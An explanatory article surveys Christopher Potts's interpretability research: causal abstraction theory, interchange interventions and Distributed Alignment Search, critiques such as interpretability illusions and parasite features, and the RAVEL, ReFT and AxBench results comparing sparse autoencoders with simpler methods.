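# Christopher Potts on causal abstraction and the limits of sparse autoencoders

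## Who Christopher Potts is and what causal abstraction says

Christopher Potts is Professor of Linguistics and, by courtesy, of Computer Science at Stanford University. One of his main subjects is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. He and his collaborators hold that an explanation of a network should be a simpler causal model of it, and that researchers should test this model by changing the network's internal states and checking whether the model predicts the effects. If it does, they call the model a causal abstraction of the network. In 2025 his group published AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders, then the most popular interpretability tool, did worse than methods that need much less computation.

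Potts came to this work from formal linguistics. According to Academic Tree's *Christopher Potts* page, he received his doctorate from UC Santa Cruz in 2003, under Geoffrey Pullum, with a thesis on the logic of conventional implicatures. These are meanings that a word carries by convention, in addition to the speaker's main assertion. For example, "even Sam passed" asserts that Sam passed and also conveys that this was unexpected. His later work, listed on his publications page, *Papers*, shifts toward large datasets and neural networks. It includes a 2013 collection of sentences annotated for sentiment and a large 2015 corpus for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

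In the abstract of his talk *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, Potts says that early language-processing systems had hand-designed structure, which made them systematic and easy to interpret but also brittle. Networks that learn from data are far more flexible, but their solutions are often opaque and unsystematic. Potts used causal abstraction to try to combine the strengths of both.

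Atticus Geiger is the first author of most of the theoretical papers. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and Jing Huang led many of the later experiments and benchmarks, and Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman are frequent co-authors. Outside interpretability, Potts's work includes the 2015 inference corpus SNLI, the benchmarking platform Dynabench, the DSPy framework for building programs out of language-model calls, the prize-winning 2024 paper *Mission: Impossible Language Models* and the Stanford course CS224u on natural language understanding. He also writes for the blog of Bigspin, an AI company, often with Moritz Sudhof.

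### Information in a network and information it uses

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation or representation, for each position in the text, and the next layer computes its own lists from those. An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a space with a thousand axes. A direction in that space defines a weighted sum of the numbers, such as 0.9 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. Directions matter because a concept is usually spread across several numbers, and a single number is often involved in several concepts. An intervention overwrites some or all of an activation partway through the computation and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

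The usual way to look for a concept without interventions is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. A probe can succeed on information that the network does not use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first tracking whether a review is favourable and the second tracking its length, and the final layer uses only the first. A probe for length will score perfectly, but overwriting the second number will never change the network's output. The probe has found a correlation between activations and inputs, and only an intervention can show whether the output depends on the information it detected.

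That distinction matters in practice to Potts, who in *Causal abstraction for faithful, human-interpretable model explanations* (2023) ties trust, safety and reducing bias to knowing whether and how models represent and use concepts that people understand. An auditor who finds a protected attribute in a model's activations still has to find out whether the model's decisions depend on it.

### The test

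A causal abstraction analysis begins with a high-level model, which is a short program with named variables. For expressions of the form a × (b + c), the program might compute S = b + c and then output a × S. The program is a hypothesis about how the network computes its answers. Another program could multiply out the brackets and give the same answers without computing S.

A map called an alignment then assigns each variable of the program to a separate part of the network and defines which values of that part correspond to which values of the variable. The high-level model omits anything in the network that the map doesn't cover.

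The third step compares two routes. On one, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the resulting state into the program's terms. On the other, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the program with it. If L is the network, H the program, i an intervention, ω the translation of interventions and τ the translation of states, the requirement is

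τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i))

where "Solve" means the values that all the variables take once the model has run. If the equation holds for every intervention the map covers, H is an exact abstraction of L.

The standard way to intervene is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. It replaces part of the network's activation on one input, the base, with the value that part takes on another input, the source. Potts (2026) gives an example in *Methodological disaster zone*, his annotations to his own comic rap about interpretability research. The network correctly answers 16 for the base, 2 × (3 + 5), and 9 for the source, 3 × (2 + 1). The hypothesis is that a certain internal representation stores the inner sum. If the network works as the program does, copying that representation's value from the source run into the base run should make it compute 2 × (2 +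 1) and answer 6.

The answer 6 is informative because it is the answer to neither input. If the network had still answered 16, the swapped part would have carried nothing that mattered to this calculation. An answer of 9 would suggest that the part carried the finished product, or the whole source problem. Potts treats one success as only a bit of evidence; the evidence is stronger if the swap works for all relevant inputs.

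Interchange intervention accuracy turns this into a score. It is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. Here are four invented swaps of the inner sum:

| Base | Source | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × (3 + 5) | 3 × (2 + 1) | 6 | 6 |
| 4 × (1 + 1) | 2 × (3 + 5) | 32 | 32 |
| 3 × (2 + 1) | 5 × (4 + 2) | 18 | 18 |
| 5 × (4 + 2) | 4 × (1 + 1) | 10 | 30 |

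Three of the four match, so the accuracy is 75%. The swap had no effect in the last row. The choice of pairs matters a lot. If the base and the source have the same inner sum, the program predicts no change, and a part of the network that does nothing will pass. When every base is its own source, the score only measures how often the network's answers agree with the program's.

### From MoNLI to a named theory

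According to Potts, Vig and colleagues were the first to develop interchange interventions for neural networks, in a 2020 study of gender bias in a language model. Geiger independently rediscovered the technique, building on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern on abstraction between causal models. The group's first study came out shortly afterwards.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) asked in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* whether a network could learn how negation reverses inference. For example, "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". They built a dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), of 2,678 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. In 1,202 of the pairs, the differing word is within the scope of "not". For instance, "The three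 children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Without "not" in both sentences, the entailment runs the other way.

They first tested BERT, an early language model, after training it on SNLI. It got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right, but only 2.2% of the pairs with it. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so BERT was handling negated sentences almost exactly as if "not" were absent. This is largely because only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences. After further training on negated pairs, BERT got 90.0% right on negated pairs whose swapped words had never appeared under "not" in its training data, and its accuracy on SNLI barely fell.

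Geiger and his co-authors regarded even this as weak evidence about BERT's internals, because success on a generalization task has no formal link to any particular internal structure. So they wrote a program that solves MoNLI. It finds the relation between the two differing words, stores it in a variable called *lexrel*, reverses it if "not" is present and returns the result. Probing results were consistent with BERT having such a variable. They then used interventions as a stricter test. If some representation in BERT corresponds to *lexrel*, replacing it with the one from a pair with the opposite relation should flip the answer. On large subsets of MoNLI, BERT's behaviour under intervention matched the program's. The title rightly claims only that such models "partially embed" the theory, because the program does not account for how BERT reaches its answers on the remaining examples.

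The following year Geiger, Hanson Lu, Icard and Potts published *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, which gave the approach its name.

### The 2025 formal statement

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* with Potts among its eleven authors, gives the fullest version of the theory. It deals with a difficulty in the earlier mathematics. A standard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism, the rule that computes it, with a constant or a new rule, which works if each concept occupies its own set of numbers in the network but fails if several concepts share the same numbers.

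The paper illustrates this sharing with a tiny network that stores two binary inputs after rotating them by 20 degrees. The input pair (1, 0) becomes roughly (0.94, −0.34). Overwriting either stored number disturbs both inputs. Rotating the pair back, overwriting one coordinate and rotating it forward again changes only one input.

The paper introduces the "interventional" to cover such operations. An interventional is a transformation that takes a variable's old mechanism and returns a new one. For example, setting the tens digit of a number to 7 turns 342 into 372 and 518 into 578. The result depends partly on what the old mechanism would have produced, so the operation can't be represented by a constant.

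Interventionals in general are too permissive, since they can rewrite a model in any way at all. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out families of them that behave like ordinary interventions on separate parts, and call such a family an intervention algebra. It has to meet two conditions:

- Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order. Setting the tens digit and then the units digit is the same as doing it the other way round.
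- When two interventions target the same variable, the second erases the first. Setting the tens digit to 7 and then to 4 leaves 4.

Flipping a bit fails the second condition, because flipping it twice restores the original value. The authors define "modular features" as variables that meet both conditions after a reversible change of coordinates. This definition leaves open whether concepts in networks lie along straight directions, as many researchers assume. If they do, rotations will be enough to find them. The authors prefer not to assume this, and cite small recurrent networks in which Csordás, Potts and others found nonlinear representations.

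Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and trained networks seldom meet that standard, so the paper defines a graded form of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does. An analyst chooses a measure of similarity between the two models' states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarize the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is the version that scores each output as a match or a mismatch and takes the average. For a safety-critical use, the analyst might put all the weight on a dangerous class of inputs, or report the worst case.

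The same vocabulary covers methods that were developed separately. Patching is an interchange intervention on a network. Steering, which changes a model's output by editing its activations while it runs, is also an intervention, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It can push activations to values that no real input would produce, and may even act on a part of the network that has the same value for every input, where swapping values between inputs would have no effect. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a successful interchange analysis gives some ability to control the network, but that control alone does not necessarily reveal how the network reasons.

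### Sparse autoencoders in the same terms

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Potts gives its two steps as

h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x' = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the original activation, a list of d numbers, and h is a much longer list of m numbers. The encoder matrix W_E and the offsets b_E and b_D are used to turn x into h. The function f is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a variant that produces more zeros. The decoder matrix W_D is then used to rebuild an approximation of x, called x', from h. Each column of W_D is a feature, a direction in the activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. The matching entry of h is the feature's strength on the current input.

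The SAE is trained to make x' close to x and to keep h sparse, with few entries active at a time. A common way to keep h sparse is to penalize the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Without some pressure toward sparsity, the SAE could learn to roughly copy its input, because h has more dimensions than x, and the copy would be no easier to understand than the original. When only a few features are active, a person may be able to interpret them.

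The features have no labels at first. Researchers usually give a language model a textual summary of a feature and use the description it writes as the label, a practice Potts traces to Bills and colleagues in 2023. They can check a label by asking another model to reproduce the feature's activity from the description alone. A good score shows that the description is enough to reproduce that activity, but not that the network uses the concept a human reader has in mind.

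If an SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly, Geiger and colleagues could treat it as a reversible change of coordinates, like the rotation above. In practice some error always remains, so they class SAEs as approximate transformations. Unlike Distributed Alignment Search, the group's method for learning which directions carry a given variable, an SAE is trained without a causal model. Matching its features to the variables of a hypothesis is a separate step.

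### What the theory leaves to experiment

Some conclusions follow from the definitions alone. For example, ablation disables a component of a network, often by setting it to zero or to an average value. In the 2025 framework, the matching high-level model contains only a binary variable for whether the concept has been removed. Ablation can therefore show that a network relies on a concept, but not how the network uses it.

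Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to decide whether two pairs of shapes are either both matching or both mismatched. With three shapes and four slots, there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. They could check by computer that the network agreed with the intended program in every case. When they trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it implemented that program, so they had to learn a rotation of its activations and then run the swaps. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check them all, so any score for one is based on a sample of them.

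The theory also leaves researchers a choice of tests. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that Geiger's method and two others for testing hypotheses about a network's internals each accept some hypotheses that another rejects. A report that a hypothesis passed is therefore incomplete unless it names the test, the map and the inputs.

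## Experiments that find or build causal structure in networks

Before researchers can swap a variable, they have to find where the network stores it. Early causal abstraction studies tested one group of neurons (the individual numbers in an activation) after another, and assumed that different variables occupy different neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which does neither. DAS searches for a variable along any direction in the activation space, using gradient descent, the same gradual error-reducing adjustment that trains neural networks.

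### How DAS works

DAS stores the directions it has chosen as the rows of a matrix R. The rows are orthonormal: each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. If b is the activation on the base input and s the activation on the source input, the swap is

b ← b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Rb and Rs measure how far each activation extends along the chosen directions. Rᵀ turns the difference between them into a change to the whole activation. Take activations of two numbers and a single direction, with R = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 0) and s = (0, 2):

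- Rb = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6
- Rs = 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6
- Rs − Rb = 1, so the swap adds (0.6, 0.8) to b and gives (1.6, 0.8)

The new activation's component along R is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6, the same as the source's. Its component along (−0.8, 0.6), the direction at right angles to R, is still −0.8, as in the base. Both neurons have changed, but anything the network stores at right angles to R is intact.

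To train R, the researcher runs the causal model on each pair of inputs with the variable swapped and uses its output as the correct label. DAS makes the matching swap in the network, compares the network's output with the label, and adjusts R to reduce the error while keeping the network's weights fixed.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, as in the matching task described earlier. Their causal model had one variable for each pair, recording whether its two objects matched. DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in the first layer, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search. Chance is about 50%. These scores were measured on the data DAS learned from, so they show how well a direction can fit that data but not how well it works on new inputs.

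The researchers then tested whether the network stored the relation "these two match" or only the objects themselves. They searched the directions that represented the first pair's relation for a smaller set that carried the first object's identity. They did no better than chance, so the network had apparently stored the relation itself.

BERT, trained on the negation dataset MoNLI, gave a different result. DAS found a perfect match for a causal model with one variable for negation and another for *lexrel*, the entailment relation between the two differing words. But the directions for *lexrel* split into representations of the individual words, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT was storing the two words separately at that point, so swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation.

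### Training the structure in

A year before DAS, Geiger, Wu and others used the same kind of error signal to change the network itself. Their paper *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT). In IIT, the researcher chooses a causal model and decides in advance which part of the network should hold each variable. Training then adjusts the weights until swaps have the effects that the causal model predicts. If the error reaches its minimum, the causal model is an abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. The same year, Huang and colleagues used a variant of IIT to give character-level structure to language models that process text in word fragments.

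IIT can show that a network is able to hold a given structure. To find out what structure ordinary training has produced in a model already in use, researchers have to search for it.

### A price comparison in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. With plain DAS, researchers must specify in advance how many directions a variable occupies. Alpaca's activations have 4,096 numbers, so trying every possibility would take too long. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many directions to use. It starts with blurred boundaries between the directions it swaps and those it leaves alone, and sharpens them during training until every direction is fully in one group or the other.

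The task was to answer "Yes" if an amount of money fell between two limits and "No" otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right. Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models that all solve the task perfectly, so no one could tell the models apart by their answers alone.

| Causal model | What the swapped variable stores | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
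| Left and right boundary | That, and separately whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | Both limits together | 0.72 |

The boundary checks scored clearly higher than random directions, which scored about 0.50 on the first two models and 0.60 on the others. Alpaca completed these checks by about layer 10, shortly after processing the amount, and they appeared again at the last position before the answer. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the activation space.

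The alignment also remained accurate when the questions changed. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment from questions with the limits $5.49 and $8.49, then applied it unchanged to questions with the limits $2.51 and $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first set and 0.95 on the second. It was 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the question, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False". On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA was 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca was running the same checks and narrowly missing the right answer.

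Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to evaluate "(A and B) or C" and found a direction that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. They sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded. One large group consisted mostly of inputs where "A and B" was false. For those inputs the answer is C, so a direction that tracks only C will pass. A score like bracket identity's 0.72 could likewise come from a hypothesis that is right about some inputs and wrong about others.

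In 2025 Sun, Huang and colleagues, including Potts, proposed HyperDAS, a method meant to automate the search using a hypernetwork (a network that produces another network's settings).

In another study that year, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Huang, Tao and colleagues asked whether locating causal variables helps to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the price comparison in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that it did, even on variants that could defeat other prediction methods. Roughly, a model succeeds when it matches the new input to an algorithm it already has. This result is more useful than a high IIA on familiar questions, because an auditor usually cares about untried inputs.

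### Dormant pathways

DAS looks for whatever directions make the swaps succeed, so the main objection is that it may find structure that plays no part in the network's normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda gave an early version of this argument in 2023, calling the result an interpretability illusion.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, but later layers ignore it because the network handles agreement elsewhere. The second is 0 on every real input, though later layers would choose a plural verb if it rose above 0.5. Let R point halfway between the two axes, at about (0.71, 0.71). Swapping the component along R from a plural source (1, 0) into a singular base (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The swap succeeds in making the verb plural, but only because it activates a pathway that no real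 input activates.

Wu and colleagues, including Potts and Geiger, replied in 2024. Geiger had also co-written the published version of the Makelov paper. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues argued that a direction can be genuine even if later layers ignore part of it. For example, an earlier layer might write a variable along (0.6, 0.8) while the next layer reads only the second number. Swapping along (0.6, 0.8) would then be a fair test of that variable, even though changing the first number has no effect.

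The reply shows that using an ignored direction is not enough to prove an illusion, but it doesn't show which cases are illusions. Potts accepted in 2026 that this question was still open. He regards the structure DAS finds in the disputed examples as mathematically real, but grants that a pathway no input can activate may not be relevant to anything. He compares it to being able to sing beautiful arias only under impossible cosmic circumstances, and asks whether you would care about that ability.

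A milder form of the problem affects swaps in general. In the worked example above, (1.6, 0.8) was neither the base's activation nor the source's, and perhaps no input produces it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), by Grant, Potts and others, reports that interventions always push activations away from their natural values to some degree. The paper separates harmless divergence, such as a change that later layers ignore, from pernicious divergence, which can activate hidden pathways. It also offers a version of DAS that reduces divergence while keeping the effect of the swap. Potts points out that SAEs also cause divergence when researchers put the SAEs' imperfect reconstructions back into a network.

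### Maps that can fit anything

DAS assumes that variables lie along straight directions, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from network to causal model can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm is then an abstraction of every network, for swaps between real inputs, under five assumptions:

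- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if each activation identifies its input, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. If every output can also be produced by some activation, the map can send every swapped state to one that gives the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. They prove that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

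Their experiments show that it is often possible to learn such a map. On the matching-pairs task, rotations gave much lower scores in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS study. When the map was a reversible neural network, scores were nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stores its variables. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights. However, the hypothesis that the network copies the first object stayed near 50% with every map, which the researchers attributed to the map's limited capacity.

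They also used language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", where the right continuation is "Ann". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned a simple name-order algorithm perfectly with models of all sizes before any training. For the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training was complete. The dilemma is that linear maps may miss variables that are present, while unrestricted maps make a high score meaningless.

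Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived map, since the map does in principle give control over the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. Researchers see only a small sample of a model's behaviour, and want to predict what it will do on new inputs or after further training. A contrived map is unlikely to help with either. A map that follows how the network itself handles information is more likely to help, and Geiger and his colleagues think this can partly justify using linear maps. They expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between kinds of system.

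One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this answer. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the non-linear map's accuracy collapsed. Still, Potts thinks the theorem poses a deep problem that requiring a hard generalization test will not be enough to overcome.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also give misleading results. A network may have one direction that separates inputs by a property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and another that steers an output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. In English, the subject's gender doesn't affect the verb's number, so it shouldn't in a competent model either. But a linear map can combine the two directions so that swapping "gender" changes the verb. In Makelov's illusion, the steering direction is inactive on real inputs. Here it can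 be one that the model normally uses, and the swapped activation may look quite ordinary.

The paper proves that such a map exists if the inputs are clustered tightly enough. Suppose that the two groups of inputs are at least 2δ apart along the separating direction, and that the map turns each unit of that distance into k units along the steering direction. The factor k has to be large enough to flip the output when the groups differ, but small enough that differences within a group never flip it:

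(m + t) / 2δ < k < g / w

Here t is the distance from zero at which the steering direction determines the output, and m is the greatest distance of any input from zero along that direction. g is the smallest gap between an input and the threshold, and w is the greatest width of a group along the separating direction. A suitable k exists whenever the right-hand side is larger than the left. Under stricter assumptions, Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, the maps that DAS uses.

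They then found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number on sentences held out from training. The finding is harmless in itself, because no one would propose that gender controls verb number.

Their second case is more troubling because the hypothesis is plausible. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that language models do too. If they do, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but the slightly freer map found one. When the researchers removed the two dimensions it had identified, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs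 of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't use those dimensions to add.

### Random networks and new cases

A successful swap shows that changing the chosen directions can change the output as the causal model predicts. To conclude that the network computes its own answers that way, researchers have to rule out other explanations, including chance. In the first DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues ran the method on matching-pairs networks with random weights. DAS failed on small networks, but its scores rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. A large enough network contains so many directions that some will happen to have the desired effect.

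Wu and colleagues repeated this control with a randomly initialized copy of LLaMA, the 7-billion-parameter model on which Alpaca is based. The best IIA was 69%, about the same as the 66% from always giving the most common answer. They also found directions that pushed the random network towards "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". The random network's score fell to 0% on every robustness check that Alpaca had passed. The alignment also scored 0% on a second random network.

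A test on new cases is stronger the more those cases differ from the original ones. Testing on new names exposed the non-linear maps, but testing on fresh sentences of the same type did not expose the parasitic link between gender and verbs. Removing the directions, as in the addition study, instead tests whether the network needs them.

Researchers should also test the parts of the network that a hypothesis leaves out. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten systems with known explanations, deliberately broke some of the explanations, and compared more than thirty ways of scoring them. The only measures that reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones were causal measures that also intervened on variables the explanation treats as irrelevant. IIA usually checks only the final output, so an explanation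 can get a perfect score and still have errors at intermediate steps.

Potts regards generalization to new cases as the best defence against spurious results. He points out that training the method on every relevant example would give the strongest guarantee that the causal structure is there, but would leave no unseen examples for telling real structure from spurious structure.

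## Benchmarks that compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

The experiments described so far each tested a few hypotheses about one network. A benchmark gives many methods the same task and scoring rule, so researchers can compare them directly. AxBench drew on two kinds of earlier work by Potts's group: a test of whether a method can isolate one fact inside a language model, and an efficient finetuning method adapted from the DAS swap.

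### Changing one fact at a time

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for changing one fact about an entity while leaving the others alone. In one example, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". If a method has found where the model stores a city's continent, replacing that part of the base run with the same part of the source run should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". After the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

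The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues ran the test on Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and got these scores in percent:

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Multi-task DAS is a version that also learns to leave the other facts unchanged. The ranking largely follows how much each method learned from labelled data. DAS trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. An SAE learns only to reconstruct activations, and the researchers then picked out the relevant features with a classifier trained on labels. The SAE's imperfect reconstructions also put it at a disadvantage. RAVEL is therefore good evidence for a fairly weak conclusion, that SAE features match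 these particular facts less well than directions trained to match them.

Some facts were hard to separate with any method. For example, a city's country and language tended to change together under all five supervised methods, so the model may store them together.

### From a swap to a trainable edit

Representation finetuning adapts a model by learning small edits to its activations, and leaves its weights unchanged. *ReFT* (2024), by Wu, Arora, Potts and others, derives its main version, LoReFT, from the DAS swap b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb). LoReFT has no source input to supply Rs, so it calculates the new values from the activation h that it is editing:

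h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Training sets the directions R, the matrix W and the offset b. Here b is a list of numbers, not the base activation. In the earlier example, h was (1, 0) and R was (0.6, 0.8). If Wh + b were 1.6, the edit would give (1.6, 0.8), the same result as the swap.

LoRA, which learns a small addition to the weights, was the standard way to finetune a model with few trained parameters. LoReFT trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. On eight commonsense tests with LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% and LoRA averaged 74.7%. LoRA did better on arithmetic word problems, with 46.9% against 42.6%. The paper suggests that long worked answers dilute the effect of LoReFT's edit, which is applied only to the prompt.

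These results show that editing activations can be an efficient way to change a model. They provide little evidence about how the model worked before the edits, because the edits may create new causal pathways, as *ReFT* acknowledges.

### How AxBench works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method must tell from a model's activations whether a text contains a given concept. In steering, the method must make the model include the concept in its answers.

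The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The researchers used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 synthetic training examples, of which half were responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and half were ordinary responses from the Gemma model. An example cost less than $0.00006 to make. The detection test also included harder negatives, which used a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, such a text might mention a bank that lends money.

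The main methods that work with a single direction choose it as follows:

- Difference-in-means (DiffMean) takes the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
- A linear probe learns the direction that best classifies the training texts.
- ReFT-r1, a new method in the paper, learns one direction for detection and steering together.
- The SAE method uses the feature whose label supplied the concept.
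- SAE-A ignores the labels on the features and uses whichever feature best separates the training texts.

To steer the model, each method multiplies its direction by a chosen strength and adds the result to the model's activations. The prompting baseline places an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. For detection, the baseline asks a language model to what extent the concept is present.

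The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher rating than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For steering, a language model acts as judge and awards 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points gets

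3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5

while any zero makes the overall score 0. A fluent, helpful answer that omits the concept therefore scores the same as one that repeats the concept endlessly and ignores the question. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on another five.

### Detection and steering come apart

These are the main results, averaged over the four layers. The last column gives the share of concepts on which a method steered better than the SAE, with ties counting as half.

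| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

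DiffMean and prompting outperform sparse autoencoders, but the results in the table are more mixed than the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", suggests.

Choosing the feature with labelled data raised SAE detection from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to DiffMean. So for most concepts the SAE contained a feature that could detect them, but the feature labels identified the wrong one. The detection test is rather easy. A classifier that used only word counts and no activations scored 0.914, partly because text written by a language model has telltale vocabulary.

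The better feature choice didn't improve steering at all. The gap between detection and steering is even larger for the linear probe, which detects concepts almost perfectly but has a steering score of 0.098. These results measure the difference between the information a network contains and the information it uses, over hundreds of concepts.

SAEs also steered better than the probe and the supervised steering vector (a direction trained to make responses with the concept more likely), although SAEs, unlike the other two methods, used no labelled examples.

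No method that edits activations beat prompting on average, though LoReFT was ahead by 0.003 at one of the four layers. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's did not improve. This is a problem for steering through activations in general, including the methods that Potts's own group had developed.

Taking the concepts from SAE labels helps SAEs by guaranteeing that they have a feature that is supposed to match each concept. It also hurts them, because if a label is wrong, the SAE loses points for a concept that its feature never represented, while the other methods can learn the concept from examples. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores, and note that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

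### Better features and better labels

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that AxBench used the wrong features for steering. They distinguished input features, which respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect the words it writes. One feature in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B responded strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it a little had no effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a feature associated with "hair" in a later layer made the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair.

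To find output features, they amplify a feature while the model reads a neutral phrase such as "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with that feature become more likely. The test needs only one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. Few features scored highly as both input and output features. This may explain why SAE-A failed at steering, since choosing features by how well they detect a concept tends to select input features.

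Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B using only SAE features with high output scores, and got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without the filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement, and for a small part at layer 31.

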